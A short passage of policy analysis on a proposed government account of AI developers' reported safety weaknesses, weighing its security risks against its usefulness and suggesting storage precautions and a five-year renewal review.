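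The account would be valuable to thieves because its list of the weakest safeguards and the most dangerous combinations of models would help an attacker plan. Government systems are not reliably secure. In 2015, the US disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The UK's work and pensions department was attacked in November 2026, and the Prime Minister's Office thinks AI tools probably enabled the attack. The keeper should store company names separately from weaknesses, delete details it no longer needs, and pay outside experts to try to break in.

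Reports that nobody acts on would also do harm. Developers would spend money on filings, sensitive data would accumulate, and each side might assume that the other was dealing with the danger. The law creating the account could expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it. Before deciding whether to renew it, legislators could compare the account's cost and security risks with the decisions it had changed. If the account had changed none, they should give its keeper more power or close it.
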